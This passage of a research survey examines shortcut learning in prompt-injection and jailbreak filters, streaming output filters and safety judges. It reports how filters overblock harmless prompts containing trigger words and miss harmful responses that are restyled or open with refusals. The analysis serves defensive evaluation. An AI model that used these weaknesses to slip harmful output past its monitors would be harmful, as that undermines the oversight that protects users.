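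Some of these datasets are very easy to recognise. Every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same standing instructions telling the model to keep the password secret. The training data contain no harmless questions with those instructions, so a classifier can predict the label from the instructions alone.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test requires training a new filter for each dataset held out. Training takes minutes per dataset for a simple probe but could take a lot of compute for a large fine-tuned model.

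Fomin's main filters were linear probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. The table compares this test with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
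| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

All four probes looked almost perfect in cross-validation, but two did much worse on new data. Six of the datasets also had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one when its training examples were included in training and when they were left out. The two sets of accuracy figures come from somewhat different samples.

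| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The share of harmless Enron emails that the probe wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably because the other two email datasets were almost entirely malicious (all of LLMail and 95% of BIPIA). Without Enron, the email format was therefore a good sign of an attack.

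*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar source effect in Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta. During fine-tuning, the share of harmless Wikipedia passages it flagged rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%.

Single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, since Fomin still found an average gap of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets. The failures were also hard to predict. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but the smallest Qwen probe detected none.

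### How to read the gap

The AUC for held-out datasets combines scores from 17 different probes. If one probe scored harmless prompts around 0.3 and another scored attacks around 0.2, the combined ranking would be wrong even if each probe ranked its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so part of the gap may come from shifting scores rather than from probes being less able to tell attacks from harmless prompts. But a filter in use normally has one threshold, so shifting scores would cause errors there too.

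Holding out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests and have similar activations. When Fomin held out both, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the prompts also had exact copies in other datasets. All of these prompts were harmless, so removing them would probably widen the gap.

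Probes trained on fewer datasets do even worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmless dataset and one harmful one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but they found at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 31% in HarmBench, and sometimes almost none. Fomin's Llama probe found 91% in AdvBench and 43% in HarmBench, so training on more datasets seems to help, though that probe still missed more than half of the HarmBench requests.

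A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. To see what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence pattern, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe labelled only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the figure rose to 96%. This is good evidence that the probe relied on phrasing. It doesn't show that the probe recognised harmlessness in the rephrased requests, because the test included no harmful requests in the new phrasing.

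The language models did much better when asked whether a prompt was safe. They flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost no harmless prompts. This fits the earlier finding that harmfulness is a weak feature for a probe even when the language model can detect it. Asking the model is not a general solution, though. In Fomin's tests, Llama-3.1-8B detected only 11% of injections hidden in outside text when asked directly, and 46% when the question included three examples.

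### A score for features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts inside the Llama probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. The probe gives feature *j* a weight *w_j*, and its retention score is

*r_j* = min over *i* of *w_j*^(−*i*) / *w_j*

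where *w_j*^(−*i*) is the feature's weight after retraining without dataset *i*. A score near 1 means that the weight hardly falls whichever dataset is missing. A low score means that the weight depends on one dataset.

One feature's weight fell to 3% of its original value when Fomin removed the jayavibhav dataset, even though the feature appeared much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones. Suppose the original weight was 2.00, and it fell to 0.06 without jayavibhav, 1.90 without Enron and 1.70 without Mosscap. The ratios to the original weight would be 0.03, 0.95 and 0.85, and the retention score is the lowest of them, 0.03.

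Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. By this standard, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama (14 features) and 44% in Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's share was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A feature can score low without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a type of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which features a person should examine than for choosing which ones to delete.

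Fomin also used the retention score to explain individual verdicts. A feature's contribution is usually its activation multiplied by its weight, and Fomin multiplied this by the retention score. With an activation of 1.5, the contribution of the feature above would fall from 3.0 to 0.09. The new formula changed the 20 most important features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had much higher retention scores than those that moved down, but the formula makes that almost inevitable. No one has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

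### Controls that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last one in the table on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset predictor | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 points |
| A milder version of the same reweighting | −0.5 points |
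| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Switching off 22 shortcut features | +0.7 points |

Adversarial training, which penalises the filter for keeping information about the source, had worked better on political news. Here it raised the score on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no setting that was both better overall and stable across repeated runs, though the search was not exhaustive.

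Removing the dataset directions also had uneven effects, raising the score by 21 points on LLMail and lowering it by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information the filter uses.

A second measurement supports this. A classifier can name a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the raw activations and 96.6% from the autoencoder's features. If *w* is the direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts and *Pw* is the part of it that lies within the 16 dataset directions, the overlap is

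|*Pw*|² / |*w*|²

The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the expected overlap with 16 random directions is 16/4,096, or about 0.4%. The actual overlap was 9.2%.

Detecting malice would overlap with identifying the dataset even if the filter used no shortcuts. If one dataset were wholly malicious and the other wholly harmless, the two tasks would be the same. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label, so a direction that measured malice perfectly would still help to identify them. This is probably why deleting everything that reveals the dataset harms the filter. It would be better to collect harmless and malicious prompts from the same source, in the same format.

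Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Switching off all 14 shortcut features in the Llama probe lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features may have carried the same information, as the remaining words did when Verma deleted the strongest words from news articles. But the result is equally consistent with the shortcut features having mattered little.

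### Errors caused by trigger words

Words such as "ignore" are common in prompt injections, so a filter can learn to flag them anywhere, including in a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in harmless prompts and in attacks, and calculated

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R_b*(*w*) − *R_m*(*w*)

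where *R_b* is the word's rank in the harmless prompts and *R_m* its rank in the attacks. A word that ranked 3,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks would score 2,950. A language model and three people with security expertise checked the highest-scoring words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | NotInject prompts passed | Attacks detected |
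|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 34.1% | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 34.6% | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 95.2% | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 87.3% | 77.4% |

NotInject scores mean little on their own, because a filter that passed everything would score 100%. The first three filters also blocked most ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only some of their errors.

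In a more direct test, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the 113 prompts with three trigger words and removed those words (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*). The table shows how many harmless prompts each filter blocked.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
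| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues report that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50 points. That figure seems to come from comparing the first two columns of results for LakeraGuard, but those columns cover different prompts, and each prompt in the second set has three trigger words. Removing the words is a fairer comparison, and it lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only 11 points. The largest drop was 30 points, for ProtectAIv2, and Deepset's errors hardly depended on the words.

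Trigger words cause fewer errors in recent general safety filters. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged none of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. For another filter, Granite, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. General filters mainly detect harmful content, however, so they are less likely to learn these words as cues than filters trained to detect injections. Overblocking also occurs outside artificial tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that injection detectors overblock real harmless prompts about security-related topics, and reported no known published remedy.

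### Training on harmless uses of the words

Li and Liu trained their own filter, InjecGuard, on about 77,000 prompts from 20 public datasets and added a remedy for trigger words:

1. Train the filter normally.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token is not an attack, so any token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens.
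4. Add these prompts to the training data and retrain from scratch.

| Training | NotInject prompts passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| With extra attacks in formats such as CSV and HTML | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| With extra attacks and an earlier method against shortcuts | 86.7% | 65.5% |
| With extra attacks and the new remedy | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks improved detection but increased false alarms. The new remedy reversed that increase without reducing detection, whereas the earlier method lowered detection by 10 points. Retraining from scratch was important, since fine-tuning the existing filter on the new prompts raised the NotInject score only to 68.1%.

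The NotInject result probably overstates how well the remedy works. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training prompts and the test prompts, in the same one-, two- and three-word formats, so InjecGuard may have learned partly to recognise that model's harmless prompts.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested prompt filters for six kinds of assistant, including travel and Python assistants. The harmless prompts combined an ordinary request, a phrase with trigger words and a second harmless instruction. InjecGuard wrongly flagged 98% to 99.7% of these prompts for five of the assistants, but only 0.9% for the Python assistant.

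An error in the test may have produced these figures, so they may not be strong evidence against InjecGuard. InjecGuard also missed at least 98% of the attacks in the same five areas, which means it was wrong about almost every prompt and would be almost perfect if its two labels were swapped. Reversed labels would also explain why Fmops, which blocked 94% of NotInject prompts, passed every prompt in this test, harmless or not.

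Kholkar and Ahuja then trained three filters, called CaptureGuard, on their own prompts for Python, films and shares, together with InjecGuard's public datasets. Each filter wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of harmless prompts in its own area and missed almost no attacks there. CaptureGuard passed 79.0% of NotInject's prompts, compared with 87.3% for InjecGuard, and detected 54.8% of BIPIA's injections, compared with 68.3%. Training on examples from a filter's intended setting helped in that setting, but the improvement did not extend to NotInject or BIPIA. Because GPT-4o helped write both the training and test prompts, some of the improvement may again come from its style.

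### Position and length

A request's position in the prompt can also be a cue. Li, Yu and colleagues tested StruQ, a defence that fine-tunes the assistant itself instead of adding a separate filter, by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Before StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training, it refused 6% and 90%. They call this a position shortcut. It may also be a side effect of what the model learns from StruQ, since an injection typically adds a second, unrelated task to a prompt.

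Long prompts could also cause errors if the attacks in the training data were mostly long or mostly short. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked whether length explained why safety filters were so overconfident on jailbreak prompts. They divided the prompts into three length bands and calculated each band's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

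| Filter | Length under 200 | 200 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.4% |

Liu and colleagues consider the errors similar across the length bands and conclude that the prompts' adversarial nature causes them, not their length. The errors are large in every band, so length can't be the main cause. But Llama Guard 3's error was a third lower for the longest prompts than for the shortest, so length, or something that varies with it, may still have an effect.

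The same study found that a single word can greatly change a classifier's score. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" an 18.2% chance. The length check included only attacks, so it could not reveal a comparable bias against long or short prompts. Testing for that would require comparing false positive rates on harmless prompts across the same length bands.

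## Filters on outputs

An output safety filter can use the response as evidence, while a prompt filter has only the prompt. An innocent question can lead to a harmful answer, and many harmful requests end in a refusal. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested four classifiers that had been fine-tuned on prompts paired with responses. When the response was withheld, their precision was only 0.46 to 0.49, meaning that more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe.

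### Finished responses and streams

The simplest output filter reads the prompt and the finished response and returns one verdict. Llama Guard and WildGuard work this way. The user either waits for the whole response or may read harmful text before the verdict arrives.

A streaming filter updates its verdict after every token and can stop a response partway. If *x* is the prompt and *r*₁ … *r_t* are the response tokens so far, it estimates

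*p_t* = P(unsafe | *x*, *r*₁ … *r_t*)

*FreoStream* (2026) points out that the filter has to decide before it sees the rest of the output. A sentence that begins "To make this compound, you would first need" could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a set of instructions. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that judging single tokens leads to unstable decisions and frequent false positives, and proposes judging after each sentence instead.

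*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a streaming filter from Astroware AI. The filter stops a response as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Scores of 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.72 would stop the response at the fifth token, because the last two scores are the first consecutive pair to reach 0.70.

### What the earlier controls would do here

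A developer can delete the outlet's name from news articles and lose little, but hiding the prompt from an output filter would remove context the filter needs. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about bread but may not be after other questions. Although hiding the prompt would stop the filter from judging the prompt instead of the response, the developer has to leave the prompt in and train the filter not to make that mistake.

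Truncating responses is riskier than truncating news because the harmful part of a response may come late. Cutting it off leaves harmless text labeled "unsafe", and the filter can fit that label only from the prompt or the topic. Lenin and colleagues avoid this by leaving such responses out of the training loss.

Refusal phrases are a strong cue because language models use so few of them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected two models' responses to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. One of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, began half of its responses to harmful instructions with the same words.

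A developer can't delete these phrases the way they would delete datelines, because deleting "I can't help with that" may leave nothing, and deleting only "can't" reverses the meaning. A refusal is also legitimate evidence, since a response that only refuses is safe. A classifier takes a shortcut when it treats the phrase as proof that the rest of the response is safe too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) studies this shortcut in response filters by varying the refusal cue while holding the prompt and harmful content fixed, and tries to suppress the parts of the model that respond to the cue.

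Training a filter on more varied refusals might keep it from relying on standard refusal phrases. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to produce such refusals for training assistants, which cut the share of safety responses with a standard refusal opening from 93.9% to 0.2%. The average length also rose from 36 words to 117, so a filter trained on these responses could learn to rely on length instead, unless the harmful responses in its training data were about as long.

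### A filter that judged the prompt

Lenin and colleagues first trained their filter on 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe responses (2.2%) contained any safe text before the harmful text. The filter therefore had to give a high score at the first token of nearly every unsafe response, when it had seen little besides the prompt.

They tested the result on 332 counterfactual pairs. Each pair had one prompt and two responses, one that turned harmful partway through and a safe one with similar vocabulary and length.

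| Verdicts of the base filter | Share of pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful response (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
| Flagged both | 45.8% | 152 |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% | 134 |
| Flagged only the safe response | 0% | 0 |

When the filter flagged a harmful response, it typically did so too early, at a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version still in development, 37.4% of false positives came within the first three tokens.

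Lenin and colleagues conclude that the filter was judging the prompt. The stronger evidence for this is that it gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of pairs. They also cite the last row of the table, arguing that a filter that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. That argument is weak, because a filter that read the responses well would never do so. The 46 correct pairs suggest that the response had some influence, since a filter that used only the prompt would have got none right.

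Other figures suggest that the filter also used how a response opened. At least 45% of the training responses to prompts from the harmful pool were safe, so flagging every response to those prompts would have been at most about 75% accurate over the whole corpus. On HarmBench, where half of the responses to the harmful requests are safe, the base filter flagged 84.5% of the unsafe responses and none of the safe ones, which it could not have done from the prompts alone. Many of the safe responses were probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first words. In the matched pairs, the harmful response also started safely, so its opening did not show that it was harmful.

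*SafeRI* (2026) tested a token-level filter on an easier kind of pair, in which two openings answered the same prompt, one refusing or redirecting the request and the other showing willingness to comply. The filter reached an F1 of 0.902. This is good evidence that it used the response, but a filter could pass this test by recognising refusals and still fail on pairs where neither response refuses.

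### Why ordinary accuracy hides the fault

Suppose a user asks how to commit arson. One response explains how investigators work out where a fire started, and another gives usable instructions. A filter that judges only the prompt flags both. It is right about one of them, so its accuracy is 50%, but its score on matched pairs is zero because it has not told the two apart.

In an ordinary test set, the same filter can look excellent. Imagine 1,000 responses:

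- 500 harmful responses to harmful requests, all of which it flags.
- 450 safe responses to ordinary requests, all of which it passes.
- 50 safe responses to harmful requests, all of which it wrongly flags.

Its accuracy is 95% and its recall is 100%. The only sign of a problem is in the last group, which is too small to affect the total much.

For matched pairs, accuracy and the pair score are related by

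accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of pairs right − share of pairs backwards)

The base filter was therefore about 57% accurate on the 664 responses, which is close to guessing. The 13.9% figure shows more clearly how rarely the response changed the verdict.

### Labels that mark where the harm begins

Most datasets label only the whole response, but a streaming filter needs a label for every token. Marking every token of an unsafe response as unsafe pushes the filter towards relying on the prompt. *Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming filter, warns that training only on the last token encourages late detection and reliance on cues at the end of the response.

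Lenin and colleagues instead mark the onset, which is the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If *o* is the token where that passage begins, the label for token *t* is

- safe if *t* < *o*, or if the whole response is safe.
- unsafe if *t* ≥ *o*.

If a response starts out safe and then becomes harmful, the tokens within 16 places of the first harmful token get extra weight in the loss. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the harm begins at token 61. Tokens 1 to 60 are labelled safe and the rest unsafe. If the 33 tokens from 45 to 77 count three times each, they make up about 60% of the total weight (99 of 166), compared with 33% if every token counted once. The extra weight trains the filter to judge when to stop a response as well as whether to stop it.

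The base filter already had onset labels, found by asking a language model to quote the first harmful passage. The labels made little difference because the onset was nearly always the first token, so the data had to change too.

### The corrective examples

Lenin and colleagues sorted the base filter's errors into types and had language models write 106,043 new responses that targeted them. Slightly over half were unsafe, and 51.2% of the unsafe ones began with safe text such as a caveat or an overview. The team followed four rules:

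1. Every safe response has an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length.
2. The same language model writes both.
3. The model writes the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the onset is known exactly.
4. A separate judge checks both labels.

The first rule came from a failed attempt in which the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the filter started to treat whole topics as safe.

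The second rule came from a misleading result. In an early version of the corrective data, different language models had written the two halves of each pair. Training on this data raised the matched-pair score from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to the filter learning to recognise the two writers. The writing model is a source cue, like dataset identity for prompt filters, and it made the matched-pair score unreliable as a test for shortcuts.

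The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the correction worked. Lenin and colleagues do not report a matched-pair score for the released filter. Even if the same model wrote both texts in each pair, the test would somewhat favour the corrected filter, because the test pairs came from the same process as the corrective examples.

### Averaging the weights

The team trained a copy of the base filter on the corrective examples alone, and it was better at following the response but worse overall. In one early round, its F1 on the benchmarks was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the base filter. Its scores for safe and unsafe responses had moved closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. Training from scratch on all the data gave an F1 of 70.7.

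The released filter is the average of the two models:

θ(released) = ½ θ(base) + ½ θ(corrective)

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a model. If one of these numbers is 0.30 in the base filter and 0.50 in the corrected copy, it becomes 0.40. Averaging two unrelated networks this way would normally produce nonsense, but these two began from the same weights.

Averaging undoes part of the correction. In an earlier round, the equal average had a higher F1 than the corrected copy (81.0 versus 76.3), but its onset recall, or how well it detected harm that began partway through, was 47.6% rather than 72.6%. A developer who cares most about stopping harm early might prefer a mixture closer to the corrected copy.

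### What improved

Average F1 over the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The share of unsafe responses that the filter missed also fell by about a third.

| Benchmark | False positive rate, base | False positive rate, released | Miss rate, base | Miss rate, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
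| BeaverTails | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
| XSTest responses | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| All responses | 23.0% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.5% |

F1 rose most on XSTest (by 17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (by 13.0), where most responses are safe but many prompts sound harmful. These gains are consistent with the filter relying less on the prompt. But on WildGuardTest, the released filter still misses nearly a third of the harmful responses, slightly more than before.

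The overall gain is probably somewhat overstated. Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds on the benchmarks themselves, but this made little difference, since F1 was 83.3 when they chose them on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other. A larger concern is that they based the corrective examples partly on errors from the same six benchmarks. They kept the test items and their near-duplicates out of the training data, but the examples still targeted the kinds of mistake found in these benchmarks, so a new benchmark would be a fairer test.

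Some of the remaining errors are due to the benchmarks. The team reviewed 3,107 errors from a development version and judged that 19.4% involved a wrong benchmark label and 18.1% a disagreement over policy.

The released filter does about as well as the best filters that wait for the finished response, which scored 83.57 and have at least five times as many parameters. The same recipe improved a 17-language version even more, from 64.9 to 83.1, but mainly because it missed less unsafe content. Its F1 in Hindi was only 64.2. The original multilingual data had no onset labels, so training treated every unsafe response in those data as unsafe from the first token, the same labeling that caused the trouble in English.

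### Apologies and safety judges

A safety judge is a language model that rates or compares responses, usually to evaluate an AI system rather than to block its output. Judges can rely on the same phrases that filters do. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. They studied five artifacts, meaning surface features that should not affect a safety verdict: an apology, a made-up source, a closing offer of further help, longer wording with the same meaning, and the order in which the judge sees the two responses.

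In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had one artifact added. The right answer is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost, so 100 means it always won and 0 means it won as often as it lost.

In the second test, which was closer to ordinary use, the judges compared responses from two AI models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its responses had the artifact. For order, a positive score in either test means the judge preferred the response that came first.

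| Artifact | Altered copy against original, range over judges | Change in a model's win rate, range over judges |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 points |
| Order | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 points |
| Made-up source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 points |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 points |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 points |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy, most of them strongly. The effect was much smaller in the second test, probably because real responses differ in content and judges decide most comparisons on that basis. Five judges still showed a shift of 10 points or more, which could reverse the ranking of two similar models. These shifts are close to a worst case, since every response from one model carried the apology.

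Longer wording had hardly any effect in the second test. Earlier studies had found that judges prefer longer answers, but longer answers often contain more information. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning the same, most of the judges that still reacted to length in the first test preferred the shorter version.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels does not reliably reveal whether the judge relies on apologies, because responses that apologize are often also labelled safe. *UNMASK* found a similar link in the safety part of RewardBench2, where words such as "cannot" and "unable" were associated with the preferred response, with an odds ratio of 10.2. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, judges agreed with the human majority in 62% to 71% of cases, and those with higher agreement were not more resistant to artifacts.

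### What juries improve

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries of several judges, which decide by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three for their agreement with people or their resistance to artifacts, and because two of them had opposite preferences about order. This jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than most single judges, and all the juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judge or better.

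Apologies and order still affected even the best jury. A vote can cancel biases that point in opposite directions, but most judges have the same bias on apologies. Two of this jury's three members, enough for a majority, strongly preferred the apologetic copy in the first test. The researchers also seem to have chosen the jury's members using the same data they tested it on, so its advantage might be smaller on other data.

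They suggest, but did not test, that judges might do better with narrower questions about whether a response contains a specific kind of harm. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity to framing varied widely among eight judges and that one deployed filter was unaffected. They also found that a rubric restricted to harmful content cut one model's errors to about a tenth.

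### Restyled responses

Style can affect a safety judge's verdict even when the response contains no stock phrase. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, a news report and a story. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each of four safety judges missed.

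| Judge | Original responses | Range over the three styles |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% to 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% to 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% to 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% to 12% |

The largest increase, 24 points, amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful responses. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table could be.

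In the style that caused the most misses, the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses. The style may therefore have lowered their scores for all responses. If so, a different threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but setting a separate threshold for each style would be difficult in a deployed filter. Bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

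### Why long responses set off streaming filters

A judge gives one verdict per response, however long the response is. A streaming filter makes a new decision at every token, and *Kelp* notes that a single false positive is enough to stop the whole response. If each token of a safe response had a small, independent chance *q* of triggering the filter, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in *T* tokens would be

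1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

With *q* = 0.0001, this is 1% for a response of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 18% for 2,000. In practice, neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so the real figure rises more slowly with length.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a streaming filter in which the risk explicitly accumulates. At each token, a small network reads the language model's activations and estimates a hazard *q_i*, the chance that the response becomes harmful at that point. The total risk after *t* tokens is

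*R_t* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q_t*)

The risk *R_t* can never fall. If the hazard stayed at 0.0005, which is negligible for any one token, the risk would reach 10% after about 200 tokens and pass a threshold of 50% after 1,386. Training can push the hazards in safe text below this, but small errors still add up over more tokens in a long response.

To see how length affected errors, Garg and colleagues divided the safe test responses into five equal-sized groups by length. They compared TRACE with their own version of Kelp on responses from three language models. On the S-Eval benchmark, most false positives from both filters were in the longest fifth. The pattern was less regular on WildGuard, the other benchmark.

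An average false positive rate can hide errors concentrated in long responses. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of safe responses overall, and 60% of those errors fall in the longest fifth. Its false positive rate is then 15% in that fifth and 2.5% in the rest. Users who ask for long, detailed answers would be interrupted far more often than the 5% average suggests.

Length may not be the only cause. Garg and colleagues regenerated responses to the S-Eval prompts whose original responses were safe. Of the new responses, 50% to 85% were refusals, which tend to be short. So the longest safe responses are probably fuller answers about risky subjects, which are harder to classify at any length. On WildGuard, only 23% to 31% were refusals, which could help explain the weaker pattern there.

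The results for Kelp isolate the effect of repeated decisions better. Garg and colleagues used the same responses, filter and threshold in both settings, but scored finished responses by Kelp's estimate at the last token and streamed ones by its highest estimate at any token. The false positive rate was higher for streaming in all six combinations of language model and benchmark, and the average rose from 5.0% to 8.9%. For TRACE, which has a separate output trained on the accumulated risk, the average was 5.6% for finished responses and 5.2% for streaming. Training for the streaming task can evidently offset the extra chances of a false positive on average, even if errors still accumulate in the longest responses.

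Fewer decisions would also help. A filter that runs after each sentence instead of each token makes perhaps 20 decisions in a 500-token response instead of 500, but it lets each sentence finish first. Requiring several high scores in a row removes isolated errors, but a filter that needs a long run cannot flag a very short harmful response. Lenin and colleagues rejected such rules for this reason in their English filter, although the rules scored well on benchmarks, where short harmful responses are rare.

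### Response length and harmfulness scores

A judge could also make the opposite mistake and rate a long, careful explanation as safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues checked for this because their method trains models to explain their refusals, which makes the responses longer. Their judge scored harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. The table covers 998 refusals from models trained on three kinds of safety response.

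| Training responses | Refusals | Average words | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal phrases | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| An existing model's own responses | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explained refusals | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

The explained refusals were four times as long as the fixed ones but had the same average score. Across all 998 refusals, longer ones scored as slightly more harmful (correlation 0.21), the opposite of what a preference for long answers would produce. The researchers also paired each prompt with a terse refusal and a padded one that added no content, and both received the safest score.

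The check had limited power to find a bias, because 96.3% of the refusals already had the best possible score and none was longer than 95 words. It makes wordiness an unlikely explanation for the study's safety gains, but it doesn't show how the judge would score a long response that contains some harmful detail.

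## When a length penalty moves reliance to another cue

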